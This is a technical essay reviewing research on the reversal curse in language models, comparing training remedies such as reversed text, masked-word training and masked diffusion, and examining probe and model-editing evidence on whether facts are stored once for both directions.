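Ordinary next-token training on "Oda mentors Brin" never requires the model to produce "Oda" with "Brin" already in view. Four cures do:

| Cure | What the model reads | When it has to produce "Oda" |
|---|---|---|
| reversed text | ". Brin mentors Oda" | after reading "Brin" |
| masked-word training | "___ mentors Brin" | in the blank, using the words on both sides |
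| masked copies | "___ mentors Brin", a separator, then "Oda mentors Brin" | at the start of the second sentence |
| masked diffusion | the sentence with a random share of its words blanked out | whenever "Oda" is blank and "Brin" is not |

Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every text forwards and backwards. They argue that the model treats the backwards text, which looks like a role swap, as a second language and can distinguish it from forwards text by its syntax. One syntactic cue is the full stop at the start of the backwards text.

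Word-by-word reversal also scrambles names, turning "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". On an artificial task where half the facts appeared in only one direction, ordinary training scored 0% on the missing directions. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact scored 100% for both name lengths.

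Their test on invented biographies suggests that the new ability can be narrow. The model had to name a person from six details. After training on text reversed word by word, it gave the right surname 99.3% of the time and the right full name 0.0% of the time. When the reversal kept names intact, it gave the right full name 99.0% of the time and the surname alone 0.3% of the time. A model with a flexible record of the person should manage both. But this is only weak evidence for separate entries, because language models often need to spell out the start of a name before they can produce the end.

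### Why masked diffusion helps

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds, in any order. The usual explanation for its better reversal scores is that training on random blanks teaches it to predict in both directions. Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete, because filling the blank in "___ mentors Brin" trains the model to produce "Oda" to the left of "Brin", while answering the reversed question, "Brin is a student of ___", requires producing "Oda" to the right.

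They close the gap for a one-layer model. Its score for "Oda" at a blank is a sum over the visible words, and the word "Brin" contributes

α × Y(Oda, Brin).

Here Y(Oda, Brin) is a stored number that measures how strongly "Brin" supports "Oda" as the answer, and α is the attention weight from the blank to "Brin". In many modern models, position affects attention but not the content that attention retrieves, so Y is the same wherever the two words appear. Each training step on "___ mentors Brin" raises Y(Oda, Brin). If Y reaches 10 and α is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.4 in the reversed order (invented values), "Brin" adds 5 to the score for "Oda" in the first case and 4 in the second.

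To answer the reversed question, the model still has to attend to "Brin". Jeon and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how the vectors vary, that the attention scores in the two orders correlate positively on average for RoPE, the most common way of encoding relative position. For ALiBi, which just adds a bias that depends on distance, the correlation is exactly 1.

They trained one-layer models on sequences containing a pair of letters in a fixed order among placeholders, and then tested the reversed order. A next-token model scored 0% on it. The masked diffusion models learned the trained order almost perfectly with every position encoding, but differed in reverse:

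| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, length 10 | Reverse accuracy, length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| absolute (position changes the content retrieved) | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The theory predicts this ordering. Training LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on facts in one order also steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though it stayed below the probability in the trained order.

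However, the theory doesn't give the model a single fact. Asking whom Oda mentors uses a different number, Y(Brin, Oda), and nothing in the equations makes the two numbers equal. The model shares the support that "Brin" gives to "Oda" across word orders, but it shares nothing between the question whose answer is Oda and the question whose answer is Brin.

The stored number also doesn't depend on the relation, so "Brin" would make "Oda" more likely in "Brin mentors ___" too, where "Oda" is the wrong answer. The letter sequences contain no relation, so the experiment can't show whether a model would make this mistake, and Jeon and colleagues leave the problem out of their analysis.

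### Four datasets and three ways of training

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training, masked-word training and masked copies on four datasets. In each dataset, the models saw some facts in both directions and had to reverse others they had seen in only one.

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations, each with its own converse. The researchers withheld the reverse of 200 facts and trained small models from scratch.
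- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity uses the invented people from the original reversal experiments.
- Semantic Structure places nonsense words in a hierarchy, so that "gruds" are a type of "abmes" as dogs are a type of mammal.

Next-token training scored near zero on all four. The table gives the other two methods' reversal accuracies on the datasets where the researchers could also run a version that never hid the source (the entity that comes first in the original fact).

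| Dataset | Masked-word training | Masked copies | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the two language datasets, masked-word training used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while masked copies used Gemma-3 4B. These models differ in size, design and earlier training, so the first two columns don't show that masked-word training is the better cure.

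The last column is more informative. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise predicting the source before it can reverse a fact. A more mundane explanation for masked-word training is that the model learned not to output words that were never the answer. This could also explain another of their results. When they never hid the second entity, the model scored 0% at producing it even in the trained order, although it had read it in every training sentence.

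The results with masked copies are harder to explain away. The training loss covers the whole second sentence, so even when the first copy left "Oda" visible, the model had to write "Oda" in the second, which it could do by copying. It still failed on reversed questions, which suggests that it needs practice working out the name from the other entity, not just producing it.

They also ran a role-swap control, prompting models trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" with "glon are more dangerous than ___". A model that had only linked the two words would answer "femp", but the models never did, in this test or on Simple Reversal. So these cures don't work by association alone, and the trained models' answers depend on the relation in a way that the stored number in the one-layer theory cannot.

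### Comparing the two directions inside the model

To test whether the models stored a fact and its reverse as one entry, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations just before a model answered. The answer is "Brin" for "Oda mentors Brin" and "Oda" for the reverse. The activations for the two directions were far apart on average over 20 facts. In masked-word training, the reverse was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was. The researchers read this as a sign of two separate entries.

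But the model is about to output a different word from each of these states, which could separate them even if it stored the fact only once. Suppose each state is the sum of a vector of length 1 for the fact and a vector of length 3 for the coming answer, with all these vectors at right angles. The states for the two directions then share exactly the same fact vector, but their cosine is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Their cosine distance is 0.9, compared with 1 for unrelated facts. As with the swapped sentences in an earlier section, a component can have little effect on similarity and still matter. Subtracting the average state for each answer word before measuring would give a fairer comparison.

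Different answer words do not hide all similarity between facts. In the models trained on masked copies, facts with the same source were represented closer together, even though the models were about to produce different words for them. But these facts also share a visible name, which a fact and its reverse do not.

The second test checked whether the state for a fact differs from the state for its reverse in a consistent way. The researchers subtracted the reverse state from the original, did the same with the state of some other fact, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. For masked-word training, it mainly failed to distinguish them from facts with the same source.

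Coda-Forno and colleagues note that this leaves a nonlinear mapping possible. I think the test excludes even less, because the probe, like Denning and colleagues' classifier for pairs of sentences, reads only the difference between two states. Anything a fact and its reverse share cancels to zero, and a linear probe can't separate zero from an even mix of positive and negative values. The probe can detect a constant offset, but it can miss a shared component and many linear mappings.

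### Changing one direction

Editing a fact is a more direct test. An experimenter can take a fact that the model can complete in both directions, train the model to complete "Oda mentors" with a new name, "Ives", and then ask who mentors Ives. The answer should become "Oda" if the model stores one fact for both directions, and should not change if it stores a separate fact for each. A reworded question in the edited direction shows whether the edit affects more than the trained sentence. Asking whom Ives mentors shows whether the edit only linked the two names, since the model would then answer "Oda" to that question too.

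Xu, Ma and colleagues built a large set of such tests for next-token models in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023). In one, they edit a model's fact "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England" and then ask it for the capital of England. Guo, Mao and Guo ran these tests on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The table includes two editing methods from the first study, AlphaEdit and ROME, which both rewrite a small part of the weights.

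| Model | Edit | Success in the edited direction | Reverse question, before | Reverse question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | one direction (AlphaEdit) | 98.45% | 0% | 0.88% |
| Qwen-3 8B | one direction (ROME) | 98.12% | 0% | 0.26% |
| LLaDA-8B | one direction | 95.53% | 22.35% | 22.52% |
| LLaDA-8B | both directions | 97.04% | 22.35% | 42.03% |
| LLaDA-8B | both, with parts of the wording hidden | 98.49% | 22.35% | 63.24% |
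| Dream-7B | one direction | 94.93% | 20.26% | 20.13% |
| Dream-7B | both directions | 94.10% | 20.26% | 72.97% |
| Dream-7B | both, with parts of the wording hidden | 97.65% | 20.26% | 83.57% |

The zeros for the next-token models come from the design, because Xu and colleagues removed items for which the model already preferred the new answer. Failure in those models is expected because they have the reversal curse. The diffusion models are more interesting because they are much better at reversing facts, yet an edit in one direction barely changed their answers in the other.

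This result is compatible with the finding that training LLaDA in one order raises the reverse probability, because the two experiments trained different predictions. The one-direction edit hid only the second name, while Jeon and colleagues' training also hid the first, which trained the model to recover it from the second. Both results fit a model that shares what it learns between word orders but keeps a separate entry for each name it has to produce.

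Guo and colleagues also measured how much of an edit a question activates in LLaDA. After a one-direction edit, reworded questions activated about 0.61 of it and reverse questions only 0.08. After they installed the reverse direction too, reverse questions activated 0.56.

These edits may be too local to settle how the models store facts learned in training. Each edit changes a single layer, and the researchers fit it to the state at the original subject, which the reverse question leaves out. An edit could therefore miss the reverse even if training had stored the original fact in a form that works in both directions. Ordinary training on the new fact, with a limit on how far the weights could move, did no better, at 19.94% for LLaDA and 18.42% for Dream.

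### Models in which an edit does spread

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that some next-token models behave as if they stored one fact rather than two. They trained small transformers on 1,000 invented families. For 500 of these, the training text stated every family relation. For the other 500, it left out who was whose father or mother, and the models had to infer this from facts such as who was whose son.

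The outcome depended on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Every model failed on the missing relations when weight decay was low, but when it was higher, some became nearly perfect while others still failed. In the second group of families, the successful models had never been trained to produce a father's name from his child's, although they had been trained to give his name in answer to other questions, such as who his wife's husband was. So models don't always need direct training in the reverse direction to answer correctly.

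Kim and colleagues found that the successful models' hidden states fit a score of the form sᵀMo, where s and o are the vectors for two people and the matrix M represents the relation. The same matrix can be used for both directions of the relation. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1), and let M for "husband" have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere.

- Bob as Alice's husband scores 1.
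- Alice as Bob's husband, the role swap, scores 0.
- Alice as Bob's wife scores 1, if M for "wife" is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged.

In the middle layers of a successful model, exchanging the rows and columns of the matrix for one relation produced a good matrix for its converse. The unsuccessful models showed no such pattern.

The researchers then made 50 edits per model, each giving a different husband to a woman in the training data. They chose women from families whose relations had all appeared in training, so both kinds of model could already state these facts in both directions, and a reversal test on them would not have distinguished the models. Both kinds learned the new husband almost perfectly, but only the successful models also changed the related answers, such as who his wife was and who the children's father was. Across models, the fit of the matrix score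 predicted how far edits spread, with an R² of 0.939, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

The spread is an average over several related facts, so it doesn't isolate the reverse of the edited fact. Everyone in a family also shares a surname, which narrows the possible answers. Still, the contrast suggests that a transformer can store a fact in a form that serves both directions, but that it can also know both directions without doing so.

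The same edits would test whether masked-word training and masked copies create separate entries. The Simple Reversal models were trained on 19,800 facts in both directions, so an experimenter could retrain one direction of some of these facts and check whether the other changes. Kim and colleagues' edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, although the matrix pattern was clearest in layers 6 to 9, so the experimenter should try every layer before concluding that an edit does not spread.
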